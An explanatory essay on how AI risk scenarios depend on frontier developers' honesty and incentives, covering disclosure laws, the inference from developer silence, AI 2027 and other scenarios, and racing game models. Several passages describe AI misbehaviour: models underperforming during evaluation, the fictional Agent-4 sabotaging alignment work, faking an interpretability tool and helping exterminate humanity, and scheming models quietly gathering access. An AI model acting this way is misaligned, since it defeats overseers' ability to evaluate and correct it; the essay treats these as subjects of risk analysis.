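# How AI risk scenarios depend on the honesty and incentives of frontier AI developers

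## What a risk scenario assumes about the companies building AI

Scenario analysis is the practice of working out, step by step and under stated assumptions, how a risk could unfold. Researchers and governments apply it to advanced artificial intelligence because the catastrophes that worry them have not happened, which leaves no record of past cases to count. An analyst might suppose that a company has trained a model able to break into hospital networks, and then ask who learns of this, how soon, and what they do about it. The result may be a story, or a calculation with a probability at each step. In both forms much turns on the frontier developer, i.e. the company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available, and on its candour: how fully and accurately it tells outsiders what it knows about its models' dangers and its own practices. (The candour at issue is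 that of companies and their staff. Whether AI models themselves deceive people is a separate subject.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a collaboration of more than 100 independent experts, lists scenario planning, in which analysts develop plausible futures and study how risks arise in them, alongside threat modelling, the search for threats and vulnerabilities in a particular system. Developers do a good deal of threat modelling. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), they commonly consider whether their products will help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or will automate AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, organises the argument of its *Risk Report* (2026) by threat, for example, and begins with sabotage by its own models.

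Governments have written risk scenarios into rules. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to develop "systemic risk scenarios" and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. In the United States, *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Academic writers tend to prefer stories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates each of four sources of risk with invented cases. Two of these sources, competitive racing and organisational failure, concern how AI developers behave.

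### Why outsiders depend on developers for the facts

Working out a risk scenario in detail requires facts that only the developer has. Developers know what data a model was trained on, what safety problems came up in training and how the model performed on internal tests, and they leave much of this unpublished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Few outsiders can train a state-of-the-art model themselves, because it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

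Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it before or without public release, is especially hard to see because the model has no customers and isn't available for outsiders to test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand that information until it has shown this. Meanwhile, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, companies increasingly use their strongest models for AI research, so work that outsiders cannot see shapes the next generation of models. Companies can largely choose the length of the deployment lag, which is the time between a capability existing inside a company and outsiders being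 able to observe it.

New laws narrow this gap, though mostly through documents that the developer writes. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from a group advocating stricter rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Section 22757.12 does lack any power of inspection. Many governments would struggle to use such a power anyway. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to compare 24 countries and found that most were fairly well equipped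 with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Looking, understanding, reporting, acting

Suppose the hospital scenario ends well because the developer holds the model back until safeguards are ready and the hospitals fix their networks in time. This assumes that the developer looked for the danger, understood what it found, reported it, and acted on it. Scenarios often fold these four assumptions into one, such as "the developer behaves responsibly". The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* keeps them separate. Signatories undertake to identify and test for risks, analyse them, report to the EU's AI Office, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Ordinary risk management separates them less clearly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,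 Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and treats reporting as an activity that runs across these stages, so a company could complete all five without telling anyone.

Each assumption can fail while the other three hold. In the simplest case, a company does not look for problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by the company's models during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic did not notice them in its records until a rival's disclosure in July prompted it to search. It then found them within about a day and published them within about a week.

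Whether a developer understands its models is harder to judge, because competent people disagree about what a test result means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic investigated the risk and published its findings but still misjudged its models against its own threshold. Tests can also mislead developers and outside evaluators alike, because models sometimes underperform when they are being evaluated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risk does not show the risk to be low.

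Suppose a company discovers that its new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The company trains the ability away, checks that it is gone, and releases the model without reporting the episode. The released model harms nobody, but a rival about to train something similar gets no warning, and analysts estimating when such abilities will arrive put the date too late.

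A developer may also look for risks, understand them and report them, yet go ahead anyway. Many companies have adopted if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In 2025 several developers kept theirs when they announced that they could not rule out having crossed a threshold and applied the stronger safeguards. But these commitments are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. According to the essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 replaced a commitment that could have blocked a release with goals that the company grades itself against. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan may well be right that one company's pause does not make the world safer while the rest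 carry on, but a scenario that relied on the old commitment still has to be revised.

The right remedy depends on which assumption fails. Whistleblower protection may expose a danger that managers are hiding, but not one that nobody inside the company has noticed. Access to raw test records helps when the developer has misread them. If the developer has published the danger and continues anyway, more disclosure adds little, and it matters more whether anyone has the power to stop the developer.

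### Lies, omissions and mistakes

Lying by the company is only one possible reason the public does not hear about a real danger, and an analyst who assumes it in every case will get most cases wrong.

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false. A model of lying has to include the gain from being believed, the chance of exposure and the penalty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* affects the penalty by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

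Selective disclosure means saying only true things while leaving out findings that would change the listener's conclusion. A developer that publishes nine reassuring test results and withholds the tenth has not lied, although a prosecutor might call the nine misleading. A natural way to model this is to treat the results as verifiable evidence, which the developer can withhold but cannot fake because the reader can check it. The reader must then decide what to infer from the missing result, which requires knowing that there were ten tests. The California code partly addresses this. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the reason allows, and keep the full text for five years.

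A company can also disclose a finding in wording too vague or coarse to show where in a range the truth lies. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report had a central estimate just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. The public sentence matched the central estimate and left out the doubt. An analyst should treat such a statement as covering a range of possible values, and ask why the company chose that threshold.

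A company that does not test its models for dangers can stay silent about them without being dishonest. Its withholding rate, the share of its dangerous findings that it does not report, is zero because it has no findings. A risk scenario therefore needs to include the earlier decision whether to test, which depends on how much the test costs and on what the company stands to lose by knowing the result. A rule that forces developers to publish whatever they find gives them more to lose by finding something, and so may reduce testing unless the law also requires the tests.

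Lastly, the developer may simply be wrong, either through honest error or through motivated reasoning, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence in the convenient direction. The two look alike from outside, and a penalty for lying deters neither, because in both cases the speaker believes the statement. Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, and more data or a second team will shrink them. Motivated reasoning produces errors that lean one way, so averaging ten reports from the same company does not remove the bias. Removing it takes a reviewer with no stake in the launch date, or an explicit correction. A single report will seldom settle which of the two is at work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers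 remained significantly uncertain.

### What rewards silence and what rewards speaking

Revenue is the plainest reason for a company to keep quiet about risks. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties. Reports about danger also often reveal progress to rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that news of computing power moving to internal research could push competitors to speed up their own, a response known as pursuit. Developers cite this concern openly. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. Disclosure can also bring bad press and regulatory attention, and it may show attackers how to get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most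 of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details to trusted third parties, but they concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads.

Reputation, however, gives companies a reason to disclose risks. Disclosure creates a record that outsiders can check later claims against, and a company with a good record is easier to believe. Business customers who build on a model have reason to prefer a supplier that warns them. A reputation for safety can also attract staff, which matters in an industry short of experts. The State of AI, in a commentary of September 2026, described an Anthropic employee named Coxon who had joined for the company's safety reputation, and argued that willingness to name the danger had become part of its brand. Companies even have a reason to warn competitors of hazards in time, because a disaster at one could bring public anger and emergency regulation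 down on all of them.

The law and investors both give developers reasons to disclose risks and reasons to keep quiet about them. The ban on misleading statements is meant to make developers honest, but a contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that it gives them a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing cannot mislead anyone. After an accident, however, evidence that the company knew of a danger and never mentioned it becomes the most damaging evidence against it. A frank account of the risks may scare investors, but a company selling shares to the public is legally liable for how it describes those risks, and The State of AI expected this to make candour, until then free, costly. The net effect is an empirical question, and it probably depends on how close the competition is and how likely the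 danger is to become known anyway.

### What silence implies

Outsiders often know only that a developer has announced no danger. How much this should reassure them depends on how often developers withhold evidence of danger when they find it.

Suppose that 20% of evaluations find a danger, and call the withholding rate *w*. Suppose also that a developer with nothing to report stays silent. Out of 100 evaluations, 20 find a danger and the developer conceals 20*w* of them, while the other 80 are silent because there was nothing to say. The chance that a silent developer is sitting on a dangerous finding is therefore

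0.2*w* / (0.2*w* + 0.8).

Suppose an outsider believes there is a 20% chance that developers have found a problem, and then hears nothing from them. If developers report everything they find (*w* = 0), the chance falls to zero, and their silence is as good as a report that they found no problem. If they withhold half of what they find, the chance is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If they withhold everything (*w* = 1), it stays at 20%, because their silence gives the outsider no information.

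The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that clean results also go unannounced. If developers instead publish three quarters of their clean results and still withhold half of the dangerous ones, 10 dangerous cases and only 20 clean ones go unannounced. The chance that an unannounced result is dangerous then rises from the starting 20% to one in three. Silence is a bad sign whenever developers withhold a larger share of dangerous results than of clean ones.

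The formula also covers only dangers that the developer has found, but the people in the hospital care about the ones it missed too. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and developers test only half of all models, but their tests are perfect and they report everything they find. If a developer reports no danger, the chance that its model is dangerous is again about 11%, the same as for a company that tests everything and hides half of what it finds. Several smaller lapses can have nearly the same effect. A developer that tests 80% of its models, recognises 80% of the dangers in those it tests, and reports 80% of the dangers it recognises will disclose only about 51% of all dangers. When it reports none, the chance that the model is dangerous is just under 11%.

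Outsiders cannot measure *w* directly because they cannot count findings that stay hidden. Game-theoretic models of disclosure are attempts to derive *w* from the developer's incentives.

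## How published scenarios portray developers

Scenario writers can choose how often a developer withholds information, which is hard to measure in reality. They decide what the company discovers, whom it tells and when, and then work out what follows. The best-known example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

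### What a story can establish

A detailed narrative can show that a path to disaster is coherent, meaning that each event is a believable cause of the next. It can also reveal dependencies that a summary hides. To describe a company keeping its model secret, for example, a writer has to decide which officials know, what the company has promised foreign governments, and why no employee talks. The AI Futures Project reports that its research forced its writers to be much more concrete than discussions of the subject usually are. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of simulation game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

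A narrative cannot show how probable its path is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but a little less likely. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), but their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario's two endings are also not meant to be equally likely. The authors wrote the disastrous one first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point.

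### What OpenBrain tells, and to whom

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. From early 2026 it uses its own models to speed up its research, and it cites the danger of this ability as a reason not to tell the public. In January 2027 its safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, which suits its plan to focus on internal research. About 200 people at the company and 50 government officials know the model's full abilities, as do Chinese spies inside the company. Only ten of the 200 work on alignment (making a model's goals match what its makers intend).

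In AI 2027, the fictional developer OpenBrain briefs the government in February because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it, and might find out anyway. It tells others much less. In May, new security clearances lead to the sidelining or firing of some staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as external, so the institute learns nothing about the next model, Agent-3. When the President asks in August whether the AIs are really on America's side, the company answers that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, although its own researchers disagree about what goals the models have and cannot check.

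In September the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover that its work does not explain. The team asks for a halt. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

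A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and officials. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs exterminate humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing to use Agent-4. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 until their lies contradict each other, and the company shuts the model down. Humans survive, though a small group of executives and officials ends up controlling superintelligence. The authors prefer the decision to slow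 down but do not recommend the rest of that path.

### Reversing one assumption

An analyst can test how much a scenario depends on the developer's honesty by reversing a single assumption about that honesty. The analyst keeps everything before that point and works out what follows, using only causes already in the scenario. If the ending changes, it depended on the assumption. Often the scenario gives too little information to tell.

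If nobody leaked the memo, Congress and the public would remain unaware of Agent-4, and the slowdown ending would lose immense public pressure, the first of the two causes AI 2027 gives for it. The second, the committee members' own fear of misalignment, might survive, since White House staff were nervous before the leak. But there might be no committee, and the decision would then stay with managers who worry about DeepCent. The race ending would hardly change, because humanity dies in it even with the leak, the subpoenas and the committee. The leak therefore makes rescue much more likely in this scenario but does not guarantee it, and two changed votes out of ten matter as much as the whistleblower.

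If OpenBrain sent the memo to the government and the press on the day its researchers wrote it, this would gain a few weeks. Those weeks would be valuable because Agent-4 produces a year's worth of algorithmic progress in each of them, but the committee would still face the same inconclusive evidence and the same competitor two months behind.

Reporting Agent-2's abilities in January 2027 would make a bigger difference, because outsiders would have about eight months to prepare before Agent-4 appears. In the story, trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain in July, when it is too late. Early news would give them reason to ask in the winter. Outside researchers, who find the decisive evidence in the slowdown ending, could also start sooner. The usual objection that disclosure prompts rivals to catch up has less force here, because China already has spies in the company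 and steals Agent-2 in February. But the Defense Department sees the model's hacking skill as a critical military advantage, so publicity might equally bring more money and a faster race. The story does not give enough detail to tell which effect would be larger.

Honesty also stops helping once the company itself is deceived. Later in the race ending, the AI builds a fake tool for inspecting its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that the model is harmless. At that point, OpenBrain could tell the committee everything it believed and still mislead them.

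Changing one trait of a company and holding the rest fixed isolates that trait's effect, but may describe a company that could not exist, because such traits tend to go together. A firm willing to publish Agent-2's test results in January would probably also have hired more than ten alignment researchers and given London a fairer definition of deployment.

### Internal use as a risk in itself

OpenBrain's secrecy is a plot device, but the reasons for it also apply outside the story. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, sets out these reasons without characters or dates. It starts from the premise that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A company that automates their work gets further ahead, which makes its next models better at the same work. It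 therefore has a growing incentive to use its best models internally and offer less to customers, who are also a source of outside scrutiny.

The first danger is loss of control. A company may unknowingly entrust its research to a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, or even let such a model replace its safety researchers. The model can then gather access and resources undetected through its ordinary work. The second danger is concentrated power, which could arise even if the models do exactly as the company asks. Very rapid progress inside one firm could give it economic and political power before outsiders notice, and so disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

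Stix and colleagues recommend that companies disclose information about a model before they begin using it internally. A company would extend its safety policy to internal models and test them for scheming. It would then describe their capabilities, test results and safeguards in a system card, a document companies normally publish when they release a model, and share it with security-cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A supervisory board and a technical team would oversee the decision to deploy, and rules would limit who inside the company may use the model and for what. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments might offer energy and better security in return for the information.

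*AI 2027* is a useful test of this proposal because OpenBrain already follows part of it. Fifty officials know about Agent-2, including five from the US AI Safety Institute, but development does not slow down. OpenBrain does not test its models for scheming before using them internally, and it has no body with the authority to refuse that use. Its Oversight Committee is formed only after Agent-4 has taken over much of the company's daily operation, including its cybersecurity. Telling the government may also do little against the second danger if officials share in the power, as they do in the slowdown ending. Informing a wider audience, including legislators and courts, would be a better safeguard against that danger, but would make it harder to keep the details from rivals.

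It is unknown how often real companies meet the conditions for either danger. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap in information about how developers use their models internally, and their two pathways are arguments about what could happen.

### Is OpenBrain a fair portrait?

OpenBrain's leaders may strike a reader as too careless, because they let urgent memos pile up and, in the race ending, are easily satisfied that a little retraining has solved the problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the company their best guess, but concede that a real one might put significantly more or less effort into catching a scheming model. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo to leak, and the company's honesty about its findings would make no difference.

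Another doubt is whether OpenBrain would hold back Agent-2, since a company that has spent a fortune on a model would normally want to sell it. AI 2027 answers that Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, that companies commonly wait a few months before release, and that OpenBrain wants the model for research. In July 2027, competition forces OpenBrain to release a cheaper version of Agent-3, because rivals have nearly caught up with its older systems.

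The size of OpenBrain's lead is harder to defend as a general assumption. AI 2027 uses a single fictional leading company to avoid singling out a real one, which is fair, but the plot also depends on that company's lead. OpenBrain loses its advantage over DeepCent when it slows down, and recovers only because the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five next American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. If two or three companies were tied for the lead, a 6–4 vote inside one of them would have much less effect on the outcome.

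Events so far allow only a partial check of the scenario. By December 2026, only its opening chapters covered dates that had passed, and most of the plot turns that depend on candour are set in 2027. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario and so is hardly a neutral judge, credits it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, but that prediction concerned technology rather than candour.

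The prediction about secrecy has held up well. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that companies use the world's best models internally for months before anyone outside learns of them. It points out that US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 would not cover a stronger successor that the government knew little about. London's difficulty also has real counterparts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that the rules for frontier AI focus mainly on systems offered to external users. This gap may be partly a matter of interpretation, since Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 US and EU legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

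Real developers have so far been more forthcoming than OpenBrain about bad news. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027, and the public hears neither figure. Anthropic's private estimate for August 2026, just under two times, falls between them, if all three figures measure the same thing. Unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic told the public about the speed-up, though only vaguely, and let METR examine fuller evidence. It also disclosed its models' break-ins soon after finding them. Kokotajlo still expects secrecy. In a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave competition and public relations as reasons companies keep things to themselves. Nothing comparable to the leaked memo or the vote has happened, so it is not yet possible to judge whether the story is right about them.

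### A developer whose warnings go unheeded

A company can be open about a danger and still fail to prevent it, as happens in *The future of AI* (also known as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*), a set of five scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many actors control it, and each has two endings.

In the scenario "Plateau", progress slows because developers run short of good training data. In one ending, a company named OmniAI, which lets anyone download its models, develops an agent that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. OmniAI hesitates over the release, withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent, and adds protections against malicious retraining. A research collective breaks those protections in December 2027, and uncensored versions spread. OmniAI urges everyone to upgrade their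 cybersecurity, but few listen, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

If OmniAI had stayed silent, the damage would probably have been a little worse. If people had believed the warning, some would have patched their systems in time, but nobody could have recalled the models. The scenario's assumption about timing matters more. OmniAI knew about the hacking skill before the release, when a warning could still have stopped the release. Even then, the company would have needed a receptive audience, and governments in the story value open models too highly to restrict them.

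The other ending of "Plateau" illustrates why executives choose their words carefully. The head of the leading company, FrontierAI, tries to build enthusiasm for a disappointing new system and mentions in passing that an "AI winter" may be starting. AI stocks plunge and several start-ups lose their funding.

The Centre for Future Generations lists the baseline assumptions behind each scenario, a good practice that *AI 2027* follows less systematically. The assumptions for "Plateau" concern data, the reliability of agents, the pace of adoption and the supply of investment. None concerns what companies disclose, although both endings depend partly on it. Where the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* agree, they are not fully independent evidence, because the Centre informally consulted the *AI 2027* project while preparing its own.

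### A plan that does not rely on honesty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, cheating when that benefits it.

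The agreement therefore has to work between governments that expect to be deceived. In *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

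The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that governments cannot rely on AI company employees for unbiased advice, because these employees have a massive conflict of interest. It recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all of frontier developers' code, algorithms and experiments would be public. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay locked in the data centres, where a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make them very slow to steal. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centres to run their own tests.

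If every competitor saw a new algorithm at once, companies could hide less. The algorithm would also give no one a lasting advantage, so they would have less reason to race for it or play down its dangers. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice and begin to argue about whether the method is safe, whereas OpenBrain's memo reached the public only because somebody broke the rules.

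The planners also considered a milder system, in which auditors inside the data centres send out redacted reports. They estimate, very roughly, that 47% of algorithmic secrets would leak under this system, compared with 67% under total transparency. They accept the greater leakage of total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under the milder system, each company would also have a private advantage to protect, which would give it a reason to persuade the government that a risky method is safer than it sounds.

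Total transparency, like other disclosure rules, could discourage companies from running tests that might embarrass them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* lists this "safety theater" among the drawbacks and expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, says it would be hard to achieve and expects third-party auditing instead. Séb Krier objects that the plan would let a small elite decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that regulators would coordinate to ban only egregiously dangerous research directions, and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban.

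A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably seize the AI companies. It might then control the information too. Public access to the research would limit what the government could hide, but only while the government allowed that access.

If the developers in *AI 2040* were perfectly honest, the chip inspections would still be necessary because the two governments would distrust each other. The public databases would matter less, though they would still let outsiders catch honest mistakes. If developers could hide research from the monitors, much of the plan would fail, since both the agreement and the public debate depend on seeing what happens in the data centres. Even with perfect visibility, someone would still have to decide what to do, and *AI 2040* names poor judgement by governments and companies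 as its greatest current concern.

| Scenario | Assumption about developers | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the memo | OpenBrain keeps the memo internal and a whistleblower leaks it | Without a leak, the slowdown loses a main cause; the race ending barely changes |
| *AI 2027*: Agent-2 | OpenBrain hides the model's abilities from the public | Outsiders gain about eight months; the race could slow down or speed up |
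| Stix and colleagues: internal use | Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its best models | Early disclosure can prevent loss of control if tests detect scheming; it limits concentrated power only if the recipients are independent |
| Centre for Future Generations: "Plateau", second ending | OmniAI warns the public, but only after releasing the model | Silence makes the damage slightly worse; an earlier warning helps if governments act on it |
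| *AI 2040* | Companies may mislead, so outsiders inspect their research directly | Honest companies make public access less important; companies able to evade the monitors undermine the plan |

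## Game models of competition, safety and hidden progress

*AI 2027* leaves open whether early news of OpenBrain's progress would have slowed its competitors or spurred them on. Game theory offers a more disciplined approach, because an analyst must state assumptions about what each company wants, can do and knows. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no company can gain by changing only its own. The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions. Two such models give different answers about whether companies should know how far their rivals have got. This knowledge makes disaster more likely in a model from 2013, but it can make restraint possible in one from September 2026.

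### A race with a single choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

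A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster leaves every team with 0, so no team in this model cuts corners in the belief that others will bear the harm.

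The teams' capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on talent and resources rather than on skipping precautions. One example has two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because a success, which has probability *s*, pays 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one race out of *n* (the number of teams), and in those races it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

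*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that exceeds 1. In the example *s* is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%.

If each team learns its own capability but nobody else's, the equilibrium safety level becomes *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *c*/2 here. A team with the highest possible capability still chooses 0.75. Every other team chooses less, because a weak team can win only by taking risks. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk doubles to 50%.

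If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins and only its lead Δ over the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can add precautions as long as the runner-up would rather lose than take that risk, which holds up to a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster has an 80% chance. With a lead of 1 or more it can be completely safe, but two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.5 are that far apart only one time in nine. Averaged over all such draws, the risk of disaster is 52%.

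The same formulas give the probability of disaster for other cases, all with μ = 1.5:

| What the teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. Knowledge is harmful because teams can see when a little less safety would change the outcome. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on enmity. At *e* = 0.5, a lead of only 0.5 makes the leader completely safe, and leads of that size occur in 44% of races, so public knowledge is slightly safer in the middle column.

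Lower enmity reduces the risk under all three conditions. There is some reason to think that real enmity is high. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Each believes that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and sincerely thinks the world would be best served if his own company won. In the model, enmity has the same effect whether it comes from sincere belief or from greed. Cowen would like the leading companies to finish roughly level, to keep the market competitive. In the 2013 model, that is the most dangerous finish if the companies know each other's capabilities, because a leader with no margin takes no precautions.

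Adding teams usually increases the risk too, as the last column shows. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Longer races and more crowded ones

The 2013 race takes a single step, whereas in *To regulate or not* (2019) developers must complete *W* rounds of work to achieve supremacy in some field. Developers who follow safety procedures pay for them and progress more slowly, while those who skip them go faster but risk a setback, which in the basic version affects only them. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more rather than calculate the best one.

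The length of a race determines how much the final prize matters compared with what a developer earns and pays along the way. A prize of 100 adds 20 per round to a five-round race, but only 0.2 per round to a 500-round race. In the short race, precautions cost very little compared with the prize, so a developer's payoff depends almost entirely on speed.

A simplified calculation for a short race gives an idea of the consequences. Suppose that careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, that two developers of the same kind share the prize, and that a careful developer paired with a careless one gets nothing. Measured per round, a world of careful developers earns more than a world of careless ones if the chance of a setback is above one third. But if half the developers are careless to begin with, carelessness pays better, and so spreads, until that chance reaches about 78%. Between these two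 figures competition leads developers to behaviour that leaves all of them poorer. Below one third, they gain as a group by taking the risk, and a rule requiring caution would cost them more than it saved. (People outside the industry may see it differently.)

In a long race, developers stand to gain more from ordinary earnings than from the prize for finishing first, so they have more reason to avoid a setback that would wipe out those earnings. How careful they are should therefore depend on how far away they think the finish is. A company that exaggerates how close it is to a breakthrough, perhaps to impress investors, may make its rivals less cautious even if it takes no risks itself.

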